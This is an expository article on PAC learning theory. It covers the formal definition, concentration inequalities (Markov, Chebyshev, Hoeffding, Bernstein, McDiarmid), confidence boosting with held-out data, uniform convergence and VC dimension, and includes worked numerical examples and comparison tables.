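# PAC Learning: Concentration Inequalities and the Alternatives to Them

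## What PAC learning asks of a learner

Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning is a mathematical model of learning from examples. A learner receives a finite sample, outputs a rule for making predictions, and succeeds if the rule makes few errors on unseen examples. The central question is how many examples the learner needs, whatever process produced them. The textbook answers use concentration inequalities, which bound the probability that a random quantity, such as a sample average, is far from its mean. Other methods give the same kind of guarantee, and sometimes a better one. Comparing these approaches requires an exact statement of the guarantee.

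### Examples, risk and the choice of a predictor

An example z is usually a pair (x, y), where x is an object and y is the label that a predictor should give it. The learner receives a training sample S of n examples, drawn independently from the same unknown distribution D. The learner also has a hypothesis class H, a set of candidate predictors such as all straight-line fits or all decision trees of a certain depth. A loss function ℓ(h, z) scores predictor h on example z. Classification usually uses the zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, and regression often uses the squared error.

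Two averages of the loss matter. The risk is the expected loss on a new example, and the empirical risk is the average loss on the training sample:

R(h) = E[ℓ(h, z)], R̂(h) = (1/n) · (ℓ(h, z₁) + … + ℓ(h, zₙ)).

A learner should output a predictor with low risk, but it can compute only empirical risk. The obvious strategy, empirical risk minimization (ERM), outputs a predictor in H with the lowest empirical risk. Whether this works depends on H. Sutherland (2024), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, fits polynomials of rising degree to a few noisy points around a cubic curve. The cubic fit has a mean squared error of 0.23 on the training points and 0.34 on fresh ones. At degree 14, the training error rounds to 0.00, but the error on fresh points is above 778,000.

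Theorists work in two settings. In the realizable setting, some predictor in H has zero risk, so the labels follow a rule in H. The agnostic setting drops this assumption, and the learner tries to do nearly as well as the best predictor in H. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) motivates the agnostic setting with a learner who judges papayas by colour and softness. Two papayas can match on both and still taste different, in which case no rule based on those features is always right.

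### The definition and the order of its quantifiers

A class H is PAC learnable if there exist a learning algorithm A and a function n(ε, δ) such that, for every ε and δ between 0 and 1, for every distribution D under which some predictor in H has zero risk, and for every sample size n ≥ n(ε, δ),

Pr[ R(A(S)) ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ.

The agnostic version allows every distribution D and replaces the event with R(A(S)) ≤ inf_{h∈H} R(h) + ε. The smallest function n(ε, δ) that works is the sample complexity of the class. One can also fix n and solve for the error. For example, "ln(1/δ)/ε examples suffice" is equivalent to "the risk is at most ln(1/δ)/n with probability 1 − δ".

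The accuracy parameter ε is the "approximately" in "probably approximately correct". It allows for the error that comes from details of D that a finite sample misses. The confidence parameter δ is the "probably". It allows for unrepresentative samples, which can occur even when the sample is long. If 70% of papayas are tasty, for example, ten papayas picked at random will all be bad about six times in a million, and no learning method can make up for such a sample. The probability is over samples and any coin tosses inside the algorithm. It is not over distributions, as Kun stresses in a tutorial on the definition, so a learner that fails on one odd distribution in a thousand is not a PAC learner.

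The sample size n(ε, δ) comes before D in the definition, so the same sample size must work for every distribution. Reversing the order gives a much weaker property. Let H be the class of all labelings of the whole numbers, and let the learner memorise the labels in its sample and answer 0 elsewhere. For any one distribution, its risk tends to zero as n grows, because the total probability of the numbers it has not seen shrinks to zero. Yet no n works for every distribution. If D is uniform over 2n numbers, at least half the probability remains unseen after n examples. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove that every learner has this problem. For any learner given n examples, some labeling of 2n such points leads to a risk of at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

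*PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) allows a different learner for each ε and δ, whereas the definition above requires a single algorithm. This does not change which classes are learnable, because a single algorithm can use n to choose a small ε = δ = 1/k for which n examples suffice, then run the learner for that pair. It can change the number of examples needed, and some methods for reaching high confidence need to know δ in advance.

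### Two origins

The statistical half of the theory predates the name. Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971), in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*, start from Bernoulli's theorem, by which the frequency of one event in repeated trials approaches its probability. They ask when the same holds for a whole class of events at once, judged from a single sample. If an event is the set of examples on which a predictor errs, its frequency is the predictor's empirical risk. They give a sufficient condition that does not depend on the distribution, and the sample size needed for a given accuracy and confidence. They had a draft of these results in July 1966 and announced them in 1968.

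In *A Theory of the Learnable*, Valiant (1984) approached learning from the theory of computation and wanted a machine to be able to do it in reasonable time. The learner's task is to learn a concept, represented as a Boolean function. It draws positive examples from an unknown distribution and may also ask an oracle whether a given case belongs to the concept. The program it produces must never wrongly answer yes, and may wrongly answer no on only a small fraction of the positive examples. One parameter sets both that fraction and the chance of failure, though Valiant remarks that two would be more precise. The algorithm must run in time polynomial in this parameter, the number of variables and the size of the program to be learned.

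Valiant's probabilistic argument is a single lemma, which he explains with an urn. The urn holds marbles of S types in unknown proportions, and one wants a sample whose types make up all but 1% of the marbles, with probability above 99%. As long as the unseen types make up at least 1% of the marbles, every draw has at least a 1% chance of producing a new type, and that can happen at most S times. With ten types, Valiant's bound is about 2,900 draws. He proves it with a Chernoff inequality for the number of successes in independent trials, so the model relied on a concentration inequality from the start.

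Later statistical theory mostly drops the requirement that the learner run fast. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David use "PAC learning" even when they ignore running time, and so do most proofs about sample size. Valiant points out that if secure cryptography exists, then no fast algorithm learns the class of all functions that small circuits compute. A polynomial number of examples would still be enough for this class, because a finite class needs at most ln(|H|/δ)/ε examples in the realizable setting, and the logarithm of the number of polynomial-size circuits is polynomial.

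### Learning a threshold on a line

Threshold predictors on the real line are a simple infinite class for which a PAC guarantee can be proved by direct calculation. The objects are real numbers, and the predictor with threshold a labels x as 1 if x ≤ a and as 0 otherwise. (Vapnik and Chervonenkis give these rays on a line as their first example of a class.) Suppose the true threshold is a*. The learner outputs the smallest threshold consistent with the sample, which is the largest example labeled 1. If no example is labeled 1, it labels everything 0.

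Call the learned threshold â. It never exceeds a*, so the predictor errs only on points between â and a*. Now start at a* and move left until the stretch covered has probability ε. If the line runs out first, the risk is below ε whatever the sample. Otherwise, call the stretch the critical region. A single training example inside it would carry the label 1 and would pull â into the region, which leaves an error of at most ε. The risk can therefore exceed ε only if all n examples miss the region. Each misses it with probability 1 − ε, and the draws are independent, so

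Pr[ R > ε ] ≤ (1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ e^(−εn).

This is at most δ once n ≥ ln(1/δ)/ε. For 5% error and 99% confidence, 93 examples are enough. If D assigns positive probability to single points, the critical region is the shortest interval ending at a* that has probability at least ε, and the same argument applies.

The proof multiplies n probabilities and uses one fact about the class, that in every bad outcome the sample misses the same region. It involves no average, so nothing has to be close to its mean. An arbitrary ERM learner may put its threshold anywhere between the last 1 and the first 0, so it can err on either side of a*. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David treat that case with two regions and get ln(2/δ)/ε, or 106 examples. Intervals have two ends, so Kun allows each end an error of ε/2 and gets (2/ε) ln(2/δ), or 212 examples.

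The method depends on the realizable setting. With noisy labels, even the best threshold makes errors, so the learner can't rule out a threshold just because it makes an error on the sample. It has to compare error rates that it can only estimate. Sutherland tried to write an agnostic version of the threshold proof for a course but gave up because it was more complicated than hoped.

### Good on average, or good on nearly every sample

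PAC learning requires a high-probability bound, which holds on all but a δ fraction of training samples. A bound in expectation controls only the average risk over samples. The distinction matters for proofs that avoid concentration, because several of them bound only the average.

For the threshold learner, Pr[R > t] ≤ (1 − t)ⁿ for every t from 0 to 1. Integrating this bound over t gives an average of E[R] ≤ 1/(n + 1).

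Markov's inequality turns a bound on the expected risk into a high-probability bound. If X is never negative, then for any t > 0, X is at least t times the indicator of the event X ≥ t, and taking expectations gives Pr[X ≥ t] ≤ E[X]/t. Applying this to the risk R gives R ≤ E[R]/δ with probability at least 1 − δ. To offset the factor 1/δ, the sample must grow by the same factor when the average risk falls like 1/n, and by 1/δ² when it falls like 1/√n, as is common in the agnostic setting.

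For the threshold learner, the factor of 1/δ comes only from the proof, since the direct calculation gives ln(1/δ), but for other learners the factor is real. Aden-Ali, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2022), in *The One-Inclusion Graph Algorithm is not Always Optimal*, study a family of learners with the best possible order of expected error, d/n, where d is the VC dimension, a measure of how rich the class is. For most classes of practical interest, they construct a member of the family whose error is of order d/(nδ) with probability at least δ, which matches the bound from Markov's inequality. In their simplest case, D is uniform on 2n points and the correct label is always 0. At least one in every 2n + 1 possible training samples then leads to an error rate of one half. These samples are rare enough to keep the average error low, but when n is a few hundred they are too common for the learner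 to achieve low error with 99.99% confidence.

### Raising confidence with held-out data

A general remedy is to train several times and keep the best result. Suppose the loss is between 0 and 1, and n₀ examples bring the expected excess risk (the risk above that of the best predictor in the class) down to ε/4. By Markov's inequality, one run then has excess risk above ε/2 with probability at most one half. If we run the learner on k = ⌈log₂(2/δ)⌉ separate batches of n₀ examples, the runs are independent, so the probability that all of them have excess risk above ε/2 is at most 2⁻ᵏ ≤ δ/2. *Generalized Adaptive Boosting and the Geometry of Mistakes* (2026) notes that under zero-one loss, any constant failure probability below 1 would work in place of one half.

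At least one of the k predictors is now probably good, but the learner does not know which. It therefore draws v further examples, measures the average loss of each predictor on them, and outputs the one with the lowest. This is where concentration returns. Hoeffding's inequality, the standard bound for averages of bounded independent quantities, limits the chance that one such average is off by more than ε/4 to 2e^(−vε²/8). Adding up this chance over the k predictors shows that v = (8/ε²) ln(4k/δ) makes all k averages accurate with probability at least 1 − δ/2. The chosen predictor is then within ε/2 of the best of the k, and its excess risk is at most ε. In total the procedure uses

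k · n₀ + (8/ε²) ln(4k/δ)

examples, and δ enters only through logarithms. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David set the same construction as an exercise, with slightly different constants.

The held-out examples have to be fresh. As Sutherland explains, a learned predictor depends on all of its training examples, so its losses on them are not independent and Hoeffding's inequality does not apply. The inequality does apply on new data, because the k predictors are fixed in advance. It has to cover only those k predictors, 21 for a failure probability of one in a million, whereas the classical proofs have to cover the whole class.

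The threshold learner shows what each route costs at ε = 0.05:

| Route to the guarantee | Examples for δ = 0.01 | Examples for δ = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct calculation | 93 | 277 |
| Average risk and Markov's inequality | 1,999 | 19,999,999 |
| Batches and a held-out set | 26,459 | 60,048 |

At 99% confidence the batch method needs more examples than Markov's inequality alone, because the held-out set takes 8/ε² examples before any logarithmic factor. When δ is tiny, it needs far fewer. In the realizable setting, a sharper inequality for small error rates reduces the held-out set to order 1/ε, but the method is still not optimal. Aden-Ali and colleagues give the error after such boosting as of order (d/n) · ln(1/δ), while the best possible is of order d/n + ln(1/δ)/n. With d = 100 and δ of one in a million, the first is about twelve times the second, ignoring constants.

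Boosting also requires the excess risk to be nonnegative, because it uses Markov's inequality. A proper learner, one that outputs a member of H, meets this condition because its risk cannot be lower than the best in H. An improper learner can output a predictor better than every member of H, so its excess risk can be negative in the agnostic setting. If its excess risk is −0.2 on half of all samples and +0.2 on the other half, the average is zero, and we cannot tell from a bound on that average how often the learner does badly.

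## Concentration inequalities for a single predictor

Suppose we fix a predictor h before drawing the sample. Its losses ℓ(h, z₁), …, ℓ(h, zₙ) are then independent draws of one random quantity with mean R(h), and the empirical risk R̂(h) is their average. Bounding the distance between R̂(h) and R(h) therefore involves no learning, only the behavior of averages. Abu-Mostafa (2012), in *Is Learning Feasible?*, calls this the "verification" of h. The standard inequalities differ in what they assume about the losses, and a stronger assumption usually gives a smaller bound on the probability that R̂(h) is far from R(h).

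### Chebyshev's inequality

Markov's inequality applies to any nonnegative quantity, including the squared distance of X from its mean. Applying it there gives Chebyshev's inequality:

Pr[ |X − E[X]| ≥ t ] ≤ Var(X)/t².

If each loss has variance σ², the average of n independent losses has variance σ²/n, so

Pr[ |R̂(h) − R(h)| ≥ ε ] ≤ σ²/(nε²).

Chebyshev's inequality assumes only that the losses have finite variance and that their variances add, which holds if the losses are uncorrelated. A zero-one loss with mean p has variance p(1 − p), which is at most 1/4. For n = 1,000 and a deviation of 0.05, the failure probability is therefore at most 0.25/(1,000 · 0.0025) = 0.1.

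This bound is weak. If the true risk is one half, the exact probability is about 0.0017. The gap widens at higher confidence because the bound shrinks only like 1/n. To guarantee a failure probability of one in a million at the same deviation, it requires 100 million examples. Lugosi's *Concentration-of-measure inequalities* (2004) compares Chebyshev's bound with the central limit theorem, which states that an average of many independent terms is approximately normal. The theorem suggests a probability of roughly e^(−nε²/(2σ²)), which falls exponentially in n. Sutherland tabulates the difference for a single normal variable. At a failure probability of 0.00001, Chebyshev's inequality allows a deviation of 316 standard deviations, and the exponential bound allows 4.8.

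Chebyshev's inequality is the best possible bound for a variable when only its variance is known. Let X be 0 with probability 1 − δ and ±1/√δ with probability δ/2 each. Its variance is 1, and it lies 1/√δ from its mean with probability exactly δ, which equals Chebyshev's bound. A better inequality needs an assumption that excludes such variables or limits their effect on an average.

### The exponential-moment method

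Squaring is only one way to prepare a variable for Markov's inequality. The Chernoff method uses an exponential. For any s > 0, the event X − E[X] ≥ t is the same as the event e^(s(X − E[X])) ≥ e^(st), so

Pr[ X − E[X] ≥ t ] ≤ e^(−st) · E[ e^(s(X − E[X])) ].

The left side does not depend on s, so we choose the s that minimizes the right side. The expectation on the right is the moment-generating function of X − E[X].

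The method suits sums because the exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, and the expectation of a product of independent variables is the product of their expectations. A bound on the moment-generating function of one loss therefore gives a bound for the average of n losses. This step uses the full independence of the losses, whereas Chebyshev's inequality needs only that they be uncorrelated.

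The best bound from a whole-number power of X is never worse than the best exponential bound, a result Lugosi sets as an exercise. According to Ma (2022), in *Lecture Notes for Machine Learning Theory (CS229M/STATS214)*, most researchers still use exponentials because they make sums easy to handle.

### Hoeffding's lemma and inequality

Hoeffding's lemma supplies the missing bound for a variable with a limited range. If X always lies between a and b, then for every s

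E[ e^(s(X − E[X])) ] ≤ e^(s²(b−a)²/8).

To prove it, rescale X so that a = 0 and b = 1, and write μ for its mean. The function e^(sx) is convex in x, so between 0 and 1 it lies on or below the straight line joining its endpoints, which means e^(sx) ≤ 1 − x + x·e^s. Taking expectations gives E[e^(sX)] ≤ 1 − μ + μe^s. The right side is the value of E[e^(sX)] when X is a coin flip that equals 1 with probability μ and 0 otherwise, so the coin flip gives the largest possible value for a variable on [0, 1] with mean μ.

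Let ψ(s) = ln(1 − μ + μe^s). Then ψ(0) = 0 and ψ′(0) = μ. The second derivative is ψ″(s) = q(1 − q), where q = μe^s/(1 − μ + μe^s) lies between 0 and 1. This is the variance of a Bernoulli variable with mean q, so it is at most 1/4. Taylor's theorem gives ψ(s) ≤ sμ + s²/8, and subtracting sμ to centre the variable completes the proof.

For n independent losses between 0 and 1, the Chernoff method bounds the probability that the average exceeds its mean by ε by e^(−snε + ns²/8). The best choice is s = 4ε, which gives e^(−2nε²). The same argument covers deviations below the mean, and adding the two probabilities gives Hoeffding's inequality:

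Pr[ |R̂(h) − R(h)| ≥ ε ] ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

Equivalently, |R̂(h) − R(h)| ≤ √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) with probability at least 1 − δ.

For n = 1,000 and ε = 0.05, the bound is 2e^(−5), or about 0.0135, compared with 0.1 from Chebyshev's inequality. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes 2,902 examples, compared with 100 million for Chebyshev's. The bound does not depend on the distribution D or the risk, so one can compute it without knowing either. Lugosi points out that the inequalities from the Chernoff method also hold for a sample drawn without replacement from a finite population, where the draws are not independent.

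Hoeffding's bound is still about eight times the exact probability of 0.0017. Most of that factor arises because the normal distribution's tail beyond y standard deviations is about e^(−y²/2)/(y√(2π)), and Hoeffding's inequality lacks the denominator, which is about 8 here because y is about 3.2. Bentkus (2004), in *On Hoeffding's inequalities*, recounts that the 1963 bounds were not improved until 1995, when Talagrand inserted missing factors into two of them. Learning theory mostly does without these refinements, since removing a factor of 8 from the probability bound would reduce the required sample by only a few hundred examples here.

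### Sub-Gaussian variables

The proof of Hoeffding's inequality uses the limited range only through the lemma, so it works for any variable with a moment-generating function of the same form. A variable X with mean μ is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ if

E[ e^(s(X − μ)) ] ≤ e^(σ²s²/2) for every real s.

A normal variable with variance σ² satisfies this with equality, hence the name. By Hoeffding's lemma, a variable between a and b is sub-Gaussian with parameter (b − a)/2. The Chernoff method gives every sub-Gaussian variable the tail bound

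Pr[ |X − μ| ≥ t ] ≤ 2e^(−t²/(2σ²)).

When independent sub-Gaussian variables are added, their σ² values add, as variances do. An average of n of them, each with parameter σ, is therefore within σ√(2 ln(2/δ)/n) of its mean with probability at least 1 − δ.

The condition is much stronger than finite variance. Ma explains that it requires every moment of X to exist and the p-th root of E|X|^p to grow no faster than √p, up to a constant. Conversely, a variable with a tail bound of this form is sub-Gaussian, again up to a constant in σ. Many ordinary losses are not sub-Gaussian. For example, if a regression target has standard normal noise Z, the squared error contains Z², and E[e^(sZ²)] is infinite for s ≥ 1/2. Losses with still heavier tails, whose higher moments may be infinite, need other methods, such as the small-ball method.

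The parameter σ can also be far larger than the standard deviation. A loss that equals 1 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise has a standard deviation of about 0.1, but Hoeffding's lemma gives σ = 1/2, the same as for a fair coin.

### Bernstein's inequality and small error rates

Bernstein's inequality uses the variance as well as the range. Let X have mean zero, variance σ² and absolute value at most c, and expand E[e^(sX)] as a power series. The linear term vanishes because the mean is zero. For r ≥ 2, the moment E[X^r] is at most c^(r−2)σ², since r − 2 of the factors are each at most c. Summing the series gives

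E[ e^(sX) ] ≤ exp( σ²(e^(sc) − 1 − sc)/c² ).

Here σ² multiplies the whole exponent, so a small variance makes the bound small. Lugosi optimises over s to get Bennett's inequality, and then simplifies it to Bernstein's. For n independent variables of this kind,

Pr[ average ≥ ε ] ≤ exp( −nε² / (2σ² + 2cε/3) ).

Without the term 2cε/3, this would be the exponential that the central limit theorem suggests.

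The table compares the bounds on a deviation in either direction for a predictor under zero-one loss, with n = 1,000:

| Inequality | Assumption besides independence | Risk 50%, deviation 0.05 | Risk 1%, deviation 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chebyshev | finite variance | 0.10 | 0.099 |
| Hoeffding | limited range | 0.0135 | 1.64 (vacuous) |
| Bernstein | limited range and a bound on the variance | 0.0158 | 0.045 |
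| Exact binomial probability | known risk | 0.0017 | 0.0033 |

The variance is largest when the risk is one half, and Bernstein's inequality is then slightly worse than Hoeffding's. At a risk of 1%, the variance is 0.0099, about a twenty-fifth of its maximum, and Bernstein's inequality is better than Hoeffding's, as is even Chebyshev's. To estimate that risk to within 0.01 with 99% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality requires 26,492 examples, Chebyshev's 9,900 and Bernstein's 1,399.

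When σ² is below ε and c = 1, Bernstein's exponent is at least 3nε/8, so the sufficient number of examples grows like 1/ε instead of 1/ε². Lugosi explains this by the Poisson distribution, which approximates the count of rare events. The threshold learner's guarantee of ln(1/δ)/ε examples has the same 1/ε rate.

In practice the variance depends on the unknown risk. For zero-one loss, though, the variance is at most R(h), and putting that into Bernstein's inequality gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

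R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √(2R(h) ln(1/δ)/n) + 2 ln(1/δ)/(3n).

One can solve this for R(h). Suppose a fixed predictor makes 10 errors on 1,000 examples. With 99% confidence, its risk is at most 5.8% by Hoeffding's inequality, about 3.0% by Bernstein's, and about 2.0% by an exact binomial calculation.

### McDiarmid's inequality: functions other than averages

Some quantities in learning theory depend on the whole sample in a more complicated way than an average does. McDiarmid's bounded-differences inequality covers a function f of independent variables X₁, …, Xₙ under one condition: changing Xᵢ alone, whatever the others are, changes f by at most cᵢ. The variables need not share a distribution, and, as Zhao notes in *Probabilistic Methods in Combinatorics*, the constant may differ from one variable to the next. Then

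Pr[ f − E[f] ≥ t ] ≤ exp( −2t²/(c₁² + … + cₙ²) ),

and the same bound holds for deviations below the mean. For an average of losses between 0 and 1, each cᵢ is 1/n, and the result is Hoeffding's inequality again.

Ma proves the bound by revealing the variables one at a time. Let Zᵢ be the expected value of f given X₁, …, Xᵢ. Then Z₀ is the mean of f, Zₙ is f itself, and f − E[f] is the sum of the steps Dᵢ = Zᵢ − Zᵢ₋₁. Given the variables already revealed, each step has mean zero and lies in an interval of width at most cᵢ, so Hoeffding's lemma applies. The steps need not be independent, because the lemma holds conditionally. Applying it from the last step back to the first bounds E[e^(s(f − E[f]))] by the product of the factors e^(s²cᵢ²/8), and the Chernoff method then gives the tail bound.

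The inequality can show that a quantity is probably close to its mean even when the mean is hard to compute. One example is the length of the longest common subsequence of two sequences of n fair coin flips, where the matching flips must be in order but need not be adjacent. The expected length divided by n tends to a constant, and Lugosi's notes give only the bounds 0.758 and 0.838 for it. Changing one of the 2n flips changes the length by at most 1. For n = 10,000, the length is therefore within 300 of its mean except with probability at most 2e^(−9), or about 0.00025.

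In learning theory, a natural choice of f is the largest distance between risk and empirical risk over a class of predictors. Changing one example changes each empirical risk by at most 1/n, so it changes the largest distance by at most 1/n. By McDiarmid's inequality, this distance exceeds its mean by at least ε with probability at most e^(−2nε²), however rich the class is. The inequality does not bound the mean, which can be 1 for the class of all predictors.

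McDiarmid's condition is demanding because its constants must bound the largest change in f that replacing one example can cause, even at samples that almost never occur. The Efron–Stein inequality, also covered in Lugosi's notes, averages over samples instead. It bounds the variance of f by half the sum, over i, of the average squared change in f when Xᵢ is redrawn. On its own, it gives only a 1/t² tail, through Chebyshev's inequality.

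### Why a learned predictor is different

So far, we have chosen h before drawing the sample. A learner chooses ĥ after seeing the sample, so the losses of ĥ on that sample are not independent. This is why the batch method needed fresh held-out examples.

A second, more serious problem is that the expected training error of ERM's output ĥ is generally lower than its risk. For a fixed h, the expected value of R̂(h) is R(h). But ERM chooses ĥ so that R̂(ĥ) ≤ R̂(h) for every h in the class, and taking expectations gives E[R̂(ĥ)] ≤ R(h) for every such h. The expected training error of ĥ is therefore at most the risk of the best predictor in the class, while the risk of ĥ is at least that.

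The memorizing learner, which answers 0 on every point it has not seen, shows that the two problems are distinct. Suppose the objects are random points between 0 and 1 and the correct label is always 1. The learner's training error is then 0 and its risk is 1 at every sample size. Its losses on the training examples are all 0, so they are trivially independent and perfectly concentrated around their mean, but that mean is not the risk. Bousquet, Boucheron and Lugosi use a similar predictor, right on the sample and wrong everywhere else, in a tutorial on statistical learning theory to show the limits of Hoeffding's inequality.

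An exercise in *Understanding Machine Learning* shows that an ordinary class, thresholded polynomials of unlimited degree, contains the lookup table that memorizes the training data. The polynomial −∏(x − xᵢ)², with the product taken over all training points labeled 1, is zero at those points and negative everywhere else. The rule "answer 1 if the polynomial is at least 0" is therefore that lookup table, and ERM over the class can return it.

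Selection can invalidate Hoeffding's inequality even without memorization. In *Homework # 2* (2012), Abu-Mostafa asks students to simulate 1,000 fair coins, flip each 10 times, and follow three of them: the first coin, a coin picked at random, and the coin with the fewest heads. The first two obey Hoeffding's inequality, since neither choice depends on the flips. The third shows no heads in about 62% of runs, although Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that a fair coin lands all heads or all tails by 0.0135.

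The same thing happens with predictors. Let 1,000 people each guess the outcomes of 100 fair coin flips at random, and keep the best guesser. Everyone's true error rate on future flips is 50%, but the best guesser makes about 34 errors on average, a training error of 34%. If we treated this guesser as fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality would imply, with 99% confidence, that the true error is at most 34% + 15.2% = 49.2%, which is better than chance. The bound fails whenever the best guesser makes 34 errors or fewer. This happens in about 59% of experiments, while a valid 99% confidence bound would fail in at most 1%.

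Any one guesser has a probability of about 0.0009 of such a lucky score. But different guessers are lucky on different samples, and a learner that picks the lowest training error picks whichever guesser was lucky on its sample. Hoeffding's inequality shows that most samples are representative for each predictor separately, but a guarantee for a learner needs most samples to be representative simultaneously for every predictor it might choose. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities. The chance that at least one of the 1,000 guessers is lucky is therefore at most 1,000 × 0.0009, or about 0.9. To make that bound small, the sample has to be large enough that each predictor's failure probability is far below one in a thousand.

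## Uniform convergence over a class of predictors

The classical way to cover every predictor that ERM might pick is to look for samples on which all the empirical risks are accurate at once. Write G for the largest distance between risk and empirical risk over the class:

G = sup_{h∈H} |R(h) − R̂(h)|.

The supremum, sup, is the least upper bound, which equals the maximum when some predictor attains it. A class has uniform convergence if, for every ε and δ, there is a sample size, the same for every distribution, beyond which G ≤ ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

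Once G ≤ ε/2, ERM succeeds, and the proof needs no more probability. For its output ĥ and any other h in H,

R(ĥ) ≤ R̂(ĥ) + ε/2 ≤ R̂(h) + ε/2 ≤ R(h) + ε.

The first and last steps use G ≤ ε/2. The middle step holds because ĥ has the lowest empirical risk in the class.

### Finite classes and the union bound

For a single predictor, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability of a deviation above ε/2 by 2e^(−nε²/2). By the union bound, the probability that any predictor in a finite class deviates this much is at most 2|H|e^(−nε²/2). This is at most δ once

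n ≥ 2 ln(2|H|/δ)/ε².

The realizable setting allows a shorter proof. Some predictor makes no errors, so ERM outputs one with no training errors. A predictor with risk above ε gets n independent examples right with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ e^(−εn). By the union bound, the probability that any such predictor survives the sample is at most |H|e^(−εn), so it is enough that

n ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/ε.

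Like the threshold proof, this one uses no concentration inequality. An exercise in *Understanding Machine Learning* extends it to independent examples from different distributions, with the risk measured under the average of those distributions.

For a class of 2²⁰ predictors (about a million), with ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the realizable bound gives 370 examples and the agnostic bound gives about 15,330. Sutherland reduces the agnostic figure to 14,775 by observing that ERM fails only if some predictor's empirical error is too low or the best predictor's is too high, so most predictors need only a one-sided bound.

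Nearly all of the gap comes from the factor 2/ε = 40 between the two formulas. In the realizable setting, a single training error rules out a predictor, and a predictor with 5% risk makes an error about once every 20 examples. In the agnostic setting, suppose the learner has to distinguish the best predictor, with a risk of 40%, from predictors with a risk of 45%. With 370 examples, the empirical risk of any one of them has a standard deviation of about 2.5 percentage points. Among a million independent predictors, the largest underestimate of risk would typically be nearly five standard deviations, or 12 points. The standard deviation shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so reducing the error to ε takes a number of examples proportional to 1/ε².

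The required number of examples depends on the size of the class only through its logarithm, so doubling the class adds 14 examples in the realizable case and 555 in the agnostic case. But the union bound adds up failure probabilities as if the failures never overlapped. Two predictors that differ by 0.00001 in one parameter make almost the same errors, yet the bound counts both failure probabilities in full. For a class with infinitely many predictors, the union bound gives no guarantee.

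### The ghost sample and random signs

Some infinite classes have uniform convergence. Glivenko and Cantelli proved in 1933 that the fraction of a sample lying below t approaches the probability of a value below t, for all t at once. This is uniform convergence for threshold functions on the line. It seems possible because the infinitely many thresholds produce at most n + 1 different labelings of n points. The union bound cannot be applied directly to labelings instead of predictors, because two predictors can agree on the whole sample and still have different risks.

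The proof removes the risk by introducing a second sample S′ of n examples from the same distribution. It is called a ghost sample because it exists only in the proof. Write R̂′(h) for the average loss of h on S′. The risk R(h) is the expected value of R̂′(h), and moving the expectation outside the supremum can only increase the result, because a predictor chosen after seeing both samples can fit the accidents of both. Therefore

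E[G] ≤ E[ sup_{h∈H} |R̂′(h) − R̂(h)| ].

The right side depends on H only through the losses on 2n points.

The next step, symmetrization, uses the fact that zᵢ and its ghost counterpart z′ᵢ come from the same distribution. Swapping them leaves the expectation unchanged, and so does swapping them on the toss of a fair coin. In a formula, the coin is a random sign ρᵢ, equal to +1 or −1 with probability one half each:

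E[G] ≤ E[ sup_{h∈H} |(1/n) Σᵢ ρᵢ(ℓ(h, z′ᵢ) − ℓ(h, zᵢ))| ].

With the 2n points fixed, only the signs vary. The growth function τ(m) is the largest number of different labelings that H produces on any m points. The supremum therefore ranges over at most τ(2n) different sums, however many predictors H has.

Up to here the proof has used only symmetry and counting. Concentration enters with the signs. For a fixed labeling, each term in the sum lies between −1 and 1 and has mean zero, so by Hoeffding's lemma the average is sub-Gaussian with parameter 1/√n. To bound the largest of N sub-Gaussian variables X₁, …, X_N with mean zero and parameter σ, we use the exponential-moment method once more:

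e^(s·E[max Xⱼ]) ≤ E[e^(s·max Xⱼ)] ≤ Σⱼ E[e^(sXⱼ)] ≤ N·e^(σ²s²/2).

Taking logarithms and choosing s = √(2 ln N)/σ gives E[max Xⱼ] ≤ σ√(2 ln N). The variables need not be independent. Replacing the maximum by a sum is the union bound in another form. The absolute value doubles the number of variables to 2τ(2n), so

E[G] ≤ √(2 ln(2τ(2n))/n).

This bounds only the average of G. The corresponding proof in *Understanding Machine Learning* reaches high probability through Markov's inequality, at the cost of a factor 1/δ. McDiarmid's inequality, which keeps G close to its mean for any class, does much better. With probability at least 1 − δ,

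G ≤ √(2 ln(2τ(2n))/n) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

The classical proof therefore uses concentration over the random signs to bound the largest of many deviations, and concentration over the sample to show that G is close to its mean.

### Growth functions and VC dimension

If a class produces all 2^(2n) labelings of some 2n points, the bound on E[G] is about 1.67, which is vacuous. A useful bound requires ln τ(2n) to be much smaller than n. This holds for large enough n exactly when the class has finite VC dimension.

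A class shatters a set of points if it produces every labeling of them. Its VC dimension d is the size of the largest set it shatters. Thresholds, which label x as 1 if x ≤ a, shatter a single point but no pair, because they cannot label the left point 0 and the right point 1. Discs in the plane, which label the points inside them 1, shatter the corners of an equilateral triangle but no set of four points, so their VC dimension is 3 (Sutherland, 2025, *Growth Functions and VC Dimension*). A finite class H has a VC dimension of at most log₂|H|.

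| Class | Largest number of labelings of n points | For n = 20 | VC dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds on a line | n + 1 | 21 | 1 |
| Intervals on a line | n(n + 1)/2 + 1 | 211 | 2 |
| Half-planes | n² − n + 2 | 382 | 3 |
| Signs of sin(θx), one parameter θ | 2ⁿ | 1,048,576 | infinite |

The last row shows that counting parameters is not a reliable substitute for finding the VC dimension, but the two numbers agree for linear classifiers. In k dimensions, the classifiers that answer 1 when w·x ≥ 0 shatter the k coordinate vectors. They cannot shatter k + 1 vectors, because these satisfy some linear relation α₁x₁ + … + α_{k+1}x_{k+1} = 0, and we can choose its sign so that at least one coefficient is negative. If the class shattered them, some w would give w·xᵢ < 0 where αᵢ is negative and w·xᵢ ≥ 0 elsewhere. The sum of the αᵢ(w·xᵢ) would then be positive, but it must be zero. An offset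 is equivalent to an extra coordinate that always equals 1, so general halfspaces in k dimensions have VC dimension k + 1.

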